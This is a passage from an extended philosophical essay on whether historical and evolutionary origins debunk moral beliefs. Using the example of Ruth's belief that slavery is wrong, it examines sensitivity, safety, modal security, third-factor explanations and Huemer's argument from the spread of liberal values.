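The discovery gives Ruth no argument in favour of slavery, so it can weaken her belief only by showing that something is wrong with how she came to hold it, as Kahane's epistemic premise requires. Philosophers have proposed several tests for such a flaw, and they don't all give the same result in Ruth's case.

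### Would she believe it if it were false?

A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. Ruth's belief that it is raining is sensitive if she is looking out of the window, because she would see if it were dry. A doting mother's good opinion of her son is insensitive, because she would admire him whatever he was like.

To apply this test to slavery, we have to imagine that slavery was not wrong. One way is to change the facts. If the people on the plantations had been well-paid volunteers who could leave whenever they liked, Ruth would not have condemned the plantations, so her belief is sensitive in this respect. But a debunker asks what she would have believed if the kidnapping, the whipping and the sale of children had happened as they did and had not been wrong.

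Most realists hold that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been different, just as 7 could not have failed to be prime. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, an "if" sentence with an impossible supposition is true whatever follows it. So it is true that if the basic moral truths had been different, Ruth would have noticed, and her belief passes the test automatically.

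The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has done the most to develop this defence. One problem is that a lucky guess about a sum passes the test just as easily. Some philosophers therefore reject the standard theory of impossible suppositions and think we can reason sensibly about them. That makes things harder for non-naturalist realists, because if moral facts cause nothing, taking them away would leave Ruth's schooling, reading and feelings unchanged, and she would still condemn slavery.

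However, this argument requires no knowledge of history. In *No need to get up from the armchair*, Baras (2020) suggests that debunking arguments of this kind depend less on empirical research than they seem to. Ruth's discovery also has a different subject, a life in which slavery is just as wrong but she fails to see it.

### Could she easily have been wrong?

A belief is safe if the person could not easily have reached a false belief by the same method. Suppose a clock stopped at noon yesterday and you read the time from it at noon today. Your belief is true but unsafe, because a glance five minutes earlier would have misled you. Srinivasan thinks safety is the debunker's best hope. Unlike sensitivity, safety can fail for beliefs in necessary truths. Even if slavery is necessarily wrong, Ruth's method might easily have led her to the false belief that it was acceptable.

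The safety test may favour the beliefs that evolution explains best. Suppose natural selection made it almost inevitable that humans would think parents owe their own children special care. Then people could not easily have thought otherwise, so if the belief is necessarily true, it is safe. Darwin's example of sisters who think it their duty to kill their brothers shows that some creature might have had very different values, but not that we could easily have had them.

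Ruth's belief is more exposed, because widespread opposition to slavery is only two or three centuries old. One could object that she could not have been born in 1700, long before her own parents. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, points out that in some cases like this there is no other life to compare, because the person would not have existed without the influence. But the debunker does not have to imagine Ruth being born in 1700. If Brown is right that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, Ruth's grandmother might have grown up among people who thought it normal and raised her family to agree.

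History may therefore help a debunker more than biology does here. Approval of interracial marriage looks even less safe, since an American who approves of it today would have been in a tiny minority as an adult in 1958. How unsafe Ruth's belief is depends on how easily opposition to slavery could have failed to spread. On Brown's account, disapproval of slavery was less fragile than the laws.

Ruth's method is also hard to identify. If she believes whatever people around her believe, she could easily have gone wrong. But she may reply that she has never formed her beliefs this way. She read what former slaves wrote about their lives and thought about it, which people who accepted slavery in 1700 had not done. Srinivasan similarly says that her own feminist beliefs come from reflecting on women's experiences, with the help of feminist theory, and not from believing what she was taught. A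 critic will answer that this is a better method only if feminism is true. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to decide what counts as the same method, so a debunker who insists that both sides used the same one risks assuming what he needs to prove.

Ordinary investigation could settle part of this dispute. We could ask whether Ruth would have changed her mind if the slave narratives had turned out to be forgeries and the plantations had been as pleasant as their owners claimed. If she would not have, she was not relying on the narratives, even if she says she was. But investigation of this kind cannot show whether people who rely on slave narratives tend to reach the truth about slavery, because that depends on whether what happened to the slaves matters morally.

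### Does the wrongness of slavery explain her belief?

Some evidence counts against a belief by supporting the opposite view, and some only undermines the grounds for it. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) examine the principle of that name, according to which undermining evidence must give us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. If the principle is correct, an evolutionary history that gives no such reason cannot undermine our moral beliefs.

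Other philosophers think the test is whether a belief's truth helps explain why we hold it. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* quotes an example from the philosopher Matthew Bedke. Bea is convinced that invisible goblins, which cannot affect the physical world, are at war around her. A scan then shows a tumour pressing on part of her brain, and doctors know that tumours there cause similar convictions in other patients. Bea should obviously give up her belief, and a natural explanation is that goblins played no part in causing it. But her belief is also insensitive, since she would have held it even if there were no goblins, so the case does not show which test is right.

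A belief about a necessary truth shows the difference between the tests more clearly. Suppose a hypnotist makes all his clients believe that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9. He chose 9 long ago because he liked it, and he would never have used another digit. He happens to be right. The digit could not have been different, so his clients' belief is automatically sensitive. It is also safe, because they could not easily have come to believe a different digit. Yet a client who learns where her belief came from should stop relying on it until she has checked the digit.

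Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that examples like this either make no sense or involve a belief that is not secure. The client can be sure that her belief is safe only if she already knows that the digit is 9. Once she learns about the hypnotist, she has reason to doubt that her belief is safe.

This reply saves the principle but makes it less useful to a realist. To be sure that her belief is safe, Ruth, too, must already know that slavery is wrong. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, find the same difficulty in several versions of the principle. Some are so strong that they rule out clear cases of undermining, and others are too weak to block the debunking arguments.

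An explanatory test has problems too. Ruth knows that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise does not explain her belief today. The test has to allow for cases where something else, such as the motion of the Earth, explains both the belief and the fact. Some realists look for a similar connection between moral beliefs and moral truths.

If no such connection exists, naturalists can still say that slavery's wrongness helps to explain Ruth's belief, but non-naturalists cannot. Learning about 1700 makes little difference either way. It suggests that Ruth's upbringing explains her belief about slavery, but her upbringing also explains her belief that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, which her teachers passed on after chemists discovered it. The debunker has to show that nobody had similarly discovered that slavery is wrong.

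### Is it only disagreement?

Ruth already knew that intelligent people had once defended slavery, so it is not obvious why learning that she would have been one of them should trouble her more.

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. For example, he thinks a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and this memory both causes and supports his belief. "Because I grew up in England" gives only a cause. White doubts that learning about such causes threatens a belief, unless it draws attention to something else that does, such as disagreement.

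His main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth depends on the world. Philosophers from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

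White imagines a case in which Harvard had no graduate students, but any it did have would have rejected the distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but he thinks this is because capable Harvard professors would have persuaded the students, so the worry again comes from disagreement.

Vavova replies that disagreement and suspicious origins can both be evidence of error, but often of different kinds of error. If two people add up a bill and get different totals, one of them has probably made a slip. A suspicious origin suggests a more systematic fault, and can do so even when nobody disagrees. If abolition had failed everywhere, Ruth might have grown up accepting slavery along with everyone she knew. She would still have reason to worry if she found out that slave-owners had chosen every preacher and teacher in the country.

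Vavova also rejects the opposite view, which she attributes to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that people with good reasons for a belief can ignore where it came from and count themselves lucky. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine cannot respond that way.

Vavova describes an experiment to show when the response fails. You watch a short video, then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw subliminal images that pushed them towards a particular reading of the data. All of those participants found the data compelling. The experimenters won't tell you which group you were in.

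You can't dismiss this by saying that pets do help, that you believe they do, and that you were therefore lucky enough to be in the other group. The experimenter, however, can say that she was lucky not to see the images. Someone might have manipulated her too, but she has no evidence of it, whereas you have evidence that there is about a 50 per cent chance you were manipulated. Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have "good independent reason" to think you are mistaken about it. By "mistaken" she means being biased, unreliable or overconfident, as well as having a false belief.

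On this account, Cohen probably should worry. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. At least one school was therefore leading its students to a false conclusion, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Ruth may have less reason to worry. She can point out that in 1700 hardly anyone in England could read a former slave's account of slavery, and that many people accepted the fiction that slaves were prisoners of a just war. Neither point assumes that slavery is wrong. If these conditions explain why she would have accepted slavery, learning that she would have done so should worry her no more than learning that she would have been ignorant of germs.

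### What counts as independent?

The experimenter's letter gives you reason to doubt one belief, so you should set aside that belief and the data you based it on. You may still use everything else you know, such as how your grandmother behaves around dogs. It is less clear what Ruth should set aside.

If she sets aside only her belief about slavery and her arguments for it, she still believes that pain is bad, that parents suffer when someone takes their children, and that it is wrong to treat people cruelly for profit. Many people in 1700 believed these things too, although they often failed to apply them to Africans. Since she would still have held these beliefs if she had grown up in 1700, her discovery gives her little reason to doubt them.

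A debunker may object that she should set aside all her moral beliefs, because evolution or culture influenced every one of them. But then she has nothing left with which to judge whether her upbringing was better or worse than one in 1700. She cannot say that hearing from slaves improved people's judgement, because that assumes that what slaves suffer is relevant, nor can she say that modern schooling distorted her own. Without some idea of what is right and wrong, nobody can tell whether an influence makes people's moral beliefs more or less accurate. We can dismiss the man who took his number of fish from the trade deficit because we know enough about fish to see that the deficit has nothing to do with how many there are. If we assumed nothing about morality, we would not know whether sympathy, say, is as irrelevant to right and wrong as the trade deficit is to the number of fish, or as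 informative as a good survey of the oceans.

The dispute is therefore about what Ruth should do when she has no independent reason to think she is right and none to think she is wrong. Under Vavova's principle, she should revise her belief only if she has good reason to think she is mistaken, so here she may keep it. A debunker can argue that she should give it up unless she has independent reason to think she is reliable. That requirement is hard to meet for any kind of belief, since Ruth can't even check that her senses are reliable without using them.

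A global debunker needs this stronger demand, but a historical debunker doesn't. Someone who argues from 1700 can use moral assumptions that people of both periods shared to try to show that Ruth's upbringing was the worse one. Showing this would threaten her belief, but it would take evidence, and she could use the same assumptions to defend it.

Besides keeping or dropping the belief, Ruth can investigate it. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence causes worry but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that learning about the influence can still give a person reason to look into the matter further. If Ruth has never thought about slavery and has only repeated what her school taught, she might read both its defenders and its victims.

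### Do these tests discredit too much?

If Ruth had grown up in 1700, she would also have known nothing about evolution, bacteria or the age of the Earth. So she cannot adopt a rule of abandoning every belief she would have lacked with a different upbringing. The usual reply is that scientific evidence would have persuaded her in 1700, while moral arguments might not have.

Srinivasan's *Whistling a Thin Tune* examines a version of this reply by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams thought history vindicates a change of outlook if people on both sides have reason to recognise it as an improvement. He thought the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's met this standard, because Einstein's theory explains why Newton's worked as well as it did, and so Newton's followers had reason to accept it. He thought the rise of liberalism did not meet it, because defenders of the old European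 monarchies and the liberals who replaced them shared no aim by which to judge the change. Liberal ideas had won, he wrote, "but not necessarily as having won an argument".

Srinivasan objects that Williams compared Einstein's physics with a close predecessor but liberalism with a distant rival. People who explained nature by supernatural forces would not always have had reason, by their own standards, to prefer modern science, whereas liberals who supported empire did have reason to accept an anti-imperialist liberalism. If a scientific theory only has to be preferable by the standards of its nearest predecessors, moral views should be able to pass the same test.

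One test of a changed moral belief is whether people who held the earlier view had reason, by their own standards, to give it up. Opposition to slavery passes this test against the argument that captives taken in a just war could be enslaved, since people who accepted that argument had such a reason. It fails against the view that some people are born to be property, because nothing in the standards of those who held that view gave them reason to abandon it.

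Mathematics is a harder case because numbers do not cause anything. In *Debunking Arguments: Mathematics, Logic, and Modal Security* (2017), Clarke-Doane argues that if genealogical debunking arguments undermine our moral beliefs, they undermine our mathematical beliefs too. Joyce's example of an ancestor who counted three wolves into a wood and two out seems to count against this, because a true belief about how many were left made her safer. Clarke-Doane thinks people who use the example this way confuse arithmetic with logic. The ancestor needed to know that a wolf went in, then another, then another, and that only two of them came out. She could reason about that without believing that numbers exist in their own right, and the remaining wolf would have been just as dangerous if they didn't.

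One could answer that we have reason to keep our mathematical beliefs because science relies on them, including the biology that debunkers use, whereas explaining how our moral beliefs evolved doesn't require assuming any moral truths. This gives mathematics some support that ethics lacks, but that support comes from its use in science, not from how evolution produced our mathematical beliefs. A debunker who accepts this answer has to allow that a belief with an unpromising origin can have good support from elsewhere, and then rule out such support for Ruth's belief.

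Debunkers also need premises about knowledge, and those premises have histories. Srinivasan remarks that a philosopher is much more likely to believe that knowledge requires safety if she trained at Oxford in recent years. If beliefs that depend on such accidents are unjustified, so is the debunker's belief that knowledge requires safety. Street answers this kind of worry by saying that people widely agree about what counts as a reason for belief. But a single influence could have produced that agreement, as Street herself says of widespread moral agreement.

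A debunker whose argument defeats itself can't give his opponents much reason to agree with him, though, as Srinivasan admits, self-defeat does not show that he is wrong about morality. He can avoid the problem by using his opponents' own standards to argue that people who distrust brainwashing and biased experiments should distrust their own moral beliefs for the same reasons. But he then needs to show that their moral beliefs resemble those cases, which raises the difficulties about method and independence again.

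### Luck, and what a belief does

Srinivasan concludes that genealogies are weaker arguments against knowledge than they seem, but she still thinks Ruth should learn something from her discovery. If Ruth knows that slavery is wrong, and most people in 1700 did not, then Ruth must think she was lucky to grow up when she did, just as Srinivasan thinks she herself was lucky to become a feminist. Ruth can infer this only while she is sure that slavery is wrong, so the inference can't restore her belief once she has lost it.

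This inference is close to the reply that Vavova says the participant in the experiment may not make, but it can be right even if Vavova is right about the participant. The participant has evidence that she had an even chance of being misled. Ruth has learned that, if she is right, people with another upbringing went wrong, which is not by itself evidence that her own upbringing misled her.

Such claims to luck can be dangerous. Srinivasan points out that people have used them to justify ruling over those they considered less lucky. She is less troubled when black women say that living under both racism and sexism has helped them see things that others miss.

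Srinivasan also thinks genealogies can show what effects ideas have, whether or not the ideas are true. She reads Nietzsche as caring mainly about this, and gives human rights as a modern example. The historian Samuel Moyn argued that talk of human rights helped to justify Western intervention after the end of empire, and that because it dealt only with whether people have enough, it left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough to change the world. Srinivasan replies that Moyn was describing how powerful people use the idea, and that this use helps explain its success.

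Governments have used opposition to slavery in this way. In 1890 a group of mostly European governments signed a treaty in Brussels to suppress the African slave trade, and the first method it listed was organising colonial government in Africa. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule over the Congo as a campaign against slavery, while his agents forced Congolese villagers to collect rubber. This history gives Ruth no reason to think slavery is acceptable, and she can condemn what Leopold did only if she believes forced labour is wrong. But it does give her a reason to be suspicious when a government cites its opposition to slavery to justify ruling other people.

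## Can moral beliefs match moral truths that did not cause them?

Non-naturalist realists think that slavery is wrong and that its wrongness has never caused anything. If they are right, its wrongness played no part in persuading the abolitionists, or the teachers who later taught Ruth to agree with them. Yet non-naturalists think that all these people came to believe the truth. Unless something explains why their beliefs match the moral truth, the match looks like a coincidence.

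Philosophers of mathematics have a similar problem, called the Benacerraf-Field challenge. If numbers have no effects, it is hard to see how mathematicians came to have so many true beliefs about them. Hopster notes that several commentators read Street's dilemma as the moral version of this challenge. The moral problem arises whether biology or history explains our moral beliefs, as long as moral truths do not explain them.

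Two things can match without either causing the other. If you see a fire in the fireplace, you can conclude that smoke is coming out of the chimney. The smoke did not cause your belief, and your belief did not cause the smoke, but the fire caused both. Some realists think something similar happens in ethics, and they offer what philosophers call a third-factor explanation. It has two parts:

- Causal link: some third factor leads people to believe that certain things are good.
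- Moral link: according to a moral principle, that same factor makes those things good.

If both links hold, people's beliefs about these things will tend to be true, even though the moral truths did not cause those beliefs. This case differs from the fire because a moral principle, rather than causation, connects the third factor to the moral truth.

### Survival, rights and pleasure

The philosopher David Enoch defends the most widely discussed version in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He assumes that survival is "at least somewhat good". Natural selection favours traits that help creatures survive and reproduce, so it pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever promotes survival. If survival is good, the things that promote it are good too, at least to that extent.

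In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) work through an explanation of this kind for the belief that it is good to feed one's children. Feeding children keeps them alive, and it could not easily have failed to do so. Given that survival is good, it is therefore no accident that feeding them is good. It is also no accident that parents believe this, since the belief helped to keep children alive. So parents could not easily have been wrong, which makes the belief safe. This reasoning does not require the goodness of feeding children to have influenced anybody. Enoch calls such agreement between belief and truth a "pre-established harmony", Leibniz's phrase for his theory that God made mind and body agree without either acting on the other, though Enoch's version does not involve God.

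Erik Wielenberg's version concerns rights. As Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains, his third factor is a set of mental capacities, such as reason, that evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A creature needs these capacities to believe that it has rights. Wielenberg also reports wide agreement that, if there are rights, certain mental capacities are enough to give a creature rights. If the two sets of capacities are the same, any creature that can believe it has rights does have them.

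Wielenberg accepts that our having rights is in some sense an accident, since he thinks no God planned it, but he denies that this makes those rights any less real. Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 2)* reports an objection from the philosophers Baggett and Walls, who doubt that having certain mental capacities can explain why anyone has a binding obligation.

Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* uses pleasure and pain to explain how evolved moral beliefs could match moral truths. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food and took pleasure in their children's welfare pursued these things harder and so left more descendants. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, these judgements are usually true. On this account, selection made nourishing food pleasant to eat, which both made eating it good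 and led people to think so, without their having to detect a value the food already had.

Skarsaune argues that realists are safe whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, selection has pushed many of our values towards the truth. If they aren't, many ordinary beliefs are false, such as the belief that a headache is a reason to take aspirin, or that army cooks have a reason to make the food tasty. It is no objection to a theory that it implies we would be badly wrong in that case, because we would be. This cleverly avoids asserting the disputed premise, but it gives a doubter no reason to think that we are in the first situation rather than the second.

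Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is moved to make it stop. The badness of pain would then depend on the creature's attitudes, so it would not be the independent kind of value that realists believe in. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel claimed that value is independent of what people believe about value, not of what they like and dislike. On this view, a man in agony who judges that his pain isn't bad is mistaken, even though he would not be in pain if he did not mind the sensation.

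### Do these explanations argue in a circle?

All three explanations rely on a moral premise, and debunkers have asked where realists got it. Street thinks that simply assuming our values coincide with the independent truth begs the question. Korman and Locke write in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism* that third-factor theorists "seem to unabashedly beg the question".

Philosophers in a species that evolved to admire domination could reason just as Enoch does. They could argue that domination is good, that selection led them to value it, and that their values therefore match the truth. If this reasoning can support values as different as theirs and ours, we cannot use it to determine whose values are correct.

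A realist can reply that we defend our eyesight in the same way. We trust our eyes partly because selection favoured accurate ones, but biologists learned this by looking at bones and animals. If we may rely on our eyes to explain why our eyes are reliable, the realist can argue, we may also rely on our moral beliefs to explain why those beliefs are reliable.

Korman and Locke ultimately reject third-factor explanations, but they think this reply defeats the charge of circularity. They consider three rules that might support the charge. The first forbids relying on any claim that an opponent disputes, but then a sceptic who disputed everything would leave us with no justified beliefs. The second forbids using a source of information before we have independent evidence that it is reliable, but that evidence would have to come from another source, which would need checking too. The third forbids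 using beliefs to show that those same beliefs are reliable, which would rule out the defence of eyesight. We must therefore be entitled to trust some sources until we find a reason not to, and Korman and Locke see no good reason to exclude moral judgement from them.

A third-factor explanation also would not vindicate whatever people believe. Natural selection may explain why people tend to treat outsiders as mattering less, but anyone who thinks outsiders matter equally will conclude that selection pushed people away from the truth about them. People similarly use their eyes to discover optical illusions. A set of moral beliefs can therefore fail a check that relies on those same beliefs, although passing it is weaker evidence of their truth than passing a check that draws partly on independent evidence.

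Korman and Locke's own objection is that people can lose their entitlement to trust a source. Suppose you use a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, to find out who has a crush on you. Then you learn that other people's feelings have no influence on the ball. You cannot restore your confidence by reasoning that Sam has a crush on you, that the ball gave that answer, and that the ball must therefore be accurate. Korman and Locke think a third-factor theorist is in the same position after admitting that moral truths neither explain our moral beliefs nor result from them. They argue that this admission undermines the beliefs directly, whether or not it shows that they are unsafe or only luckily true, so the theorist is no longer entitled to assume that survival is good.

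Eyesight is different, because boulders help to explain our beliefs about boulders. But smoke need not explain your belief about it, so Korman and Locke cannot demand that every belief be explained by the fact it is about. They suggest instead that a belief should explain, or be explained by, some fact in the same domain.

In *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, Killoren (2021) objects that Korman and Locke do not say what counts as a domain. Astronomers believe that the sun will burn out in five billion years, and no fact about the distant future explains why they believe it. If the distant future is its own domain, astronomers ought to give up this belief. If the relevant domain is physics as a whole, they may keep it, but then a realist can ask for a similarly broad domain in ethics that contains both the moral facts and the natural facts that make them true.

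Killoren then proposes a third factor unrelated to evolution. When hoodlums burn a cat, the cat's pain both makes the burning wrong and causes an onlooker to believe that it is wrong. The belief and the wrongness are "explanatory siblings". This is a better answer to the 8-ball than Enoch's, because the onlooker is responding to the pain that supposedly makes the act wrong, while the toy's answers don't depend on anyone's feelings. But the proposal still assumes that causing pain like this is wrong.

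### Would survival explain the rejection of slavery?

Third-factor theorists mostly discuss beliefs that people have held in nearly every age, such as that parents should feed their children, and Skarsaune says he leaves political and economic influences aside. It is therefore worth trying their explanations on a belief that changed.

Hopster points out that the moral premises in Enoch's and Skarsaune's versions, "survival is good" and "pleasure is good", are compatible with many different moral judgements. Cheating, stealing and self-serving moral judgements can all help people survive, and people can take pleasure in jokes at the expense of the helpless. Most realists think judgements approving of such things are false, but the two premises do not rule them out.

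Slavery is a harder test, because people moved from one belief to its opposite. The English people who accepted slavery in 1700 and those who petitioned against it in 1833 both came from a long line of survivors. If coming from survivors makes people's moral beliefs likely to be true, it supports both beliefs, but they cannot both be true. The survival of whole societies raises the same problem, since slave-owning societies flourished for thousands of years. On Cofnas's account, hierarchy replaced the rough equality of foragers because hierarchical farming societies outlasted foraging ones, so if survival leads people to the truth, this change was also an improvement.

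Enoch's defenders could apply his principle to the slaves. If everyone's survival is good, the death rate on the sugar plantations was very bad. But natural selection led our ancestors to care mainly about the survival of themselves, their relatives and their allies. A planter who cared only about his own family's survival need not have condemned slavery. Condemning it requires believing that strangers' lives matter too, and selection did much less to produce that belief. Survival also can't fully explain why slavery was wrong, since the slave population of the United States grew and slavery there was still wrong.

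Alternatively, they could use survival to explain only how moral thinking began, and say that people later reached the truth about slavery by reasoning. But someone who cares about her own children and not about a slave's can make her views consistent by claiming some difference between the two families, as many defenders of slavery did. Survival doesn't explain why people's reasoning led them towards the truth, so something else has to explain it.

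Skarsaune's explanation runs into the same difficulty. His principle is that pain is bad for the person who feels it, but a planter could agree that whipping is bad for the slave and whip him anyway. To condemn the planter, we also need the claim that one person's pain gives other people a reason to prevent it, which Skarsaune treats as separate. He does argue that selection affects our beliefs less where pleasure and pain are not involved. One of his examples is the tendency to give outsiders less weight, which he says most people he knows reject. But an Englishman in 1700 would have known many people who accepted the enslavement of Africans. The tendency looks weak today partly because of the change we are trying to explain.

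Wielenberg's explanation is more successful, at least for beliefs about one's own rights. Slaves had the capacities that he thinks both give people rights and let them think about rights, so a slave who believed that she had a right to be free could be correct, and not by luck. But a British petitioner had to reach a true belief about other people's rights. Planters could think about rights as well as abolitionists could, and they correctly believed that they had some themselves, but they were still wrong about who else had them.

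### Cooperation and suffering

A third factor can explain why people turned against slavery only if it influenced them more in 1833 than in 1700 and is connected to the wrongness of slavery. Cooperation is one candidate. Korman and Locke mention several philosophers who rely on its value, which can account for duties to people outside the family. A realist might extend this to history by arguing that, as trade grew, people dealt with more strangers and came to see that strangers had claims on them. On this view, because cooperation is good, the change brought their beliefs closer to the truth.

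But the slave trade also needed a lot of cooperation, among merchants, insurers, ship's crews and African dealers. Realists would have to say that cooperation is good only on terms that everyone affected could reasonably accept, a standard slavery clearly fails. That makes it much less clear, however, that the third factor caused the change, since slavery was still profitable and societies that practised it were not dying out. The influence that made people's beliefs more accurate in safe times would also make them less accurate in dangerous ones, if Buchanan and Powell are right that people become more hostile to outsiders when they feel threatened.

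Suffering is more promising, and it fits Killoren's account. The suffering on the slave ships made the slave trade wrong. It also led many Britons to believe that the trade was wrong, once Clarkson had collected evidence about the ships and Equiano had published his life story. The suffering predated the 1780s, but most Britons had known little about it. This would explain the direction of the change if people who learned about the suffering were more likely to turn against slavery than to start supporting it. It also gives non-naturalists a history much like the one Luco offers naturalists, except that they think the suffering made slavery wrong, while a naturalist can say that its wrongness consisted in such harms.

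Knowing about the slaves' suffering wasn't enough to turn people against slavery. Planters and overseers saw it every day, and most of them did not change their minds. So an explanation of why other people did also has to mention that they sympathised with the slaves and had no stake in slavery. Sympathy depends on whose stories people hear, and defenders of slavery could tell stories of white colonists killed in Saint-Domingue. A realist has to explain why sympathy for the slaves brought people closer to the truth, and why sympathy for the colonists did not make slavery acceptable. That requires a view about how much each group's suffering counted for or against slavery.

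### Does historical contingency rule out a third factor?

The contingentist dilemma, a recent argument, is meant to escape third-factor replies. It resembles Street's dilemma but applies only to non-naturalism, and it emphasises cultural and psychological influences more than evolutionary ones. On this argument, Enoch may have had a good answer to Street, because humans share one evolutionary history and a single factor such as survival might connect our inherited values to the moral truth. But culture can lead people to accept almost any moral view, so the argument concludes that it is extremely implausible that some third factor connects all these influences to the truth.

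On this argument, the same objection applies to realists who think moral insight is a by-product of a general ability to form true beliefs. Even if their view answers Street, it does not explain why moral reasoning would lead people to the truth when fashion and prejudice can take that reasoning to any conclusion.

The history of slavery supports part of this. The belief that slavery is wrong had no survival advantage over the earlier belief that it was acceptable, and it is hard to think of one factor that would explain both the abolition of slavery and the growing approval of interracial marriage. But we can infer little about why people hold a particular belief from the range of things they can believe. People have blamed disease on curses, bad air and the position of the planets, but that does not make it a coincidence that doctors today are right about germs. Whether it is a coincidence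 depends on how doctors came to believe in them. Similarly, to explain the rejection of slavery, a realist needs a factor that accounts for that belief, not one that covers every moral belief in history.

The dilemma also depends on an unusual definition of a contingent influence, as one that may affect our attitudes without making them reliably match the moral truths that non-naturalists believe in. Given this definition, it is hardly surprising that no third factor can make a contingent influence reliable. But a debunker then has to show that the testimony of former slaves was contingent in this sense, not just that it was a cultural influence.

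The dilemma assumes that moral progress has happened and that social science can explain it. For example, growing trade between countries might lead people to think better of foreigners, and so make countries more peaceful. A non-naturalist could accept that explanation and add the moral principle that foreigners deserve as much respect as anyone else. The social explanation and the principle together form a third-factor explanation. The principle is meant to explain why it was not just luck that people changed for the better, though it does not explain why they changed.

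So the contingentist dilemma works against Enoch's explanation but not against every explanation that realists could devise for a particular change. Devising one, however, requires a more controversial moral premise. A planter could agree that survival is somewhat good, but he would not agree that a slave's suffering matters as much as his own, and without some premise like that, the suffering of slaves does not explain why slavery was wrong. The more a third factor helps to explain why people turned against slavery, the closer its moral premise comes to saying that slavery is wrong. The comparison with eyesight is less helpful here, because two people who disagree about whether there is a boulder in the road can both go and look, whereas the planter and the abolitionist disagree about the premise that is supposed to show whose judgement is reliable.

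The reasoning is less circular for people who already thought it wrong to treat anyone cruelly for profit and who turned against slavery when they learned the facts, because the moral premise can be one they had accepted all along. This does not work for people who knew the facts and thought that the suffering of Africans did not matter.

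## Is the spread of liberal values evidence of moral truth?

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer argues that liberal beliefs spread because they are true and people slowly came to see this. He treats the history of moral beliefs as data and asks what would best explain it. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A doctor makes one when she diagnoses measles because it would account for a patient's fever, cough and rash. Huemer wants an argument that doesn't first assume slavery is wrong, because a planter who thought that a slave's suffering did not matter could accept every fact about slavery and still defend it.

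### The trend and how Huemer explains it

Huemer cites changes in many areas of life. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval courts could execute people for gossip or for stealing cabbages. In 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over insulting remarks, which would be unthinkable now. Most governments have since abolished torture, every government has outlawed slavery, women have won the vote, and Britain and France have lost their empires. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by 2010. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal.

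He gives three reasons to think this was not random drift. The changes fit together, because they all express equal respect for persons. They have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. If each change had a separate explanation, these patterns would be a coincidence. Lincoln freed slaves partly to win the Civil War, but that does not explain why Brazil freed its slaves in 1888, or why women won the vote.

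Huemer compares the spread of liberal values with the history of science. In an ancient Egyptian story, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois said that a muskrat had made the land by piling mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt and America now agree about how the Earth formed, because there was a truth to find and people had some means of finding it. Huemer argues that if there are moral truths, we should expect the same pattern of early disagreement and slow convergence.

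On Huemer's account, people can grasp some moral truths by reflection, but emotion, upbringing and self-interest bias them. Some people are less biased than others, but hardly anyone can get far from the views of their own society, so even reformers see only part of the truth. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 that governments should tolerate other religions but not atheists, because he thought atheists could not be trusted to keep an oath. Once people accepted Locke's view, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and because thoughtful people are more likely to become writers, professors or politicians.

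Since he thinks moral facts cause nothing, he cannot say that the injustice of slavery pushed anyone to abolish it. He says instead that it made abolition predictable:

1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to think that slavery is seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they think are seriously unjust.
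5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, and the account of reformers gives that step only modest support. Aristotle and the American senators who defended slavery were also educated and influential. Their example suggests cleverness and a good position help people spread their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true.

### Has the trend lasted?

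Huemer's figures on democracy ended in 2010, when he thought it "poised to take over the globe". It has since retreated. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), based on ratings by thousands of experts, concludes that the democratic gains made since 1978 have been lost. According to The Wire, the institute counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 per cent of the world's population living in autocracies. Delgado's *Informe V-Dem 2026* reports that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. A second index, which leaves out most long-established Western democracies, shows a similar decline. El Periódico's *La democracia retrocede en el mundo* (2026) reports that it classes 56 per cent of 137 countries as autocracies, the highest share since the index began in 2006.

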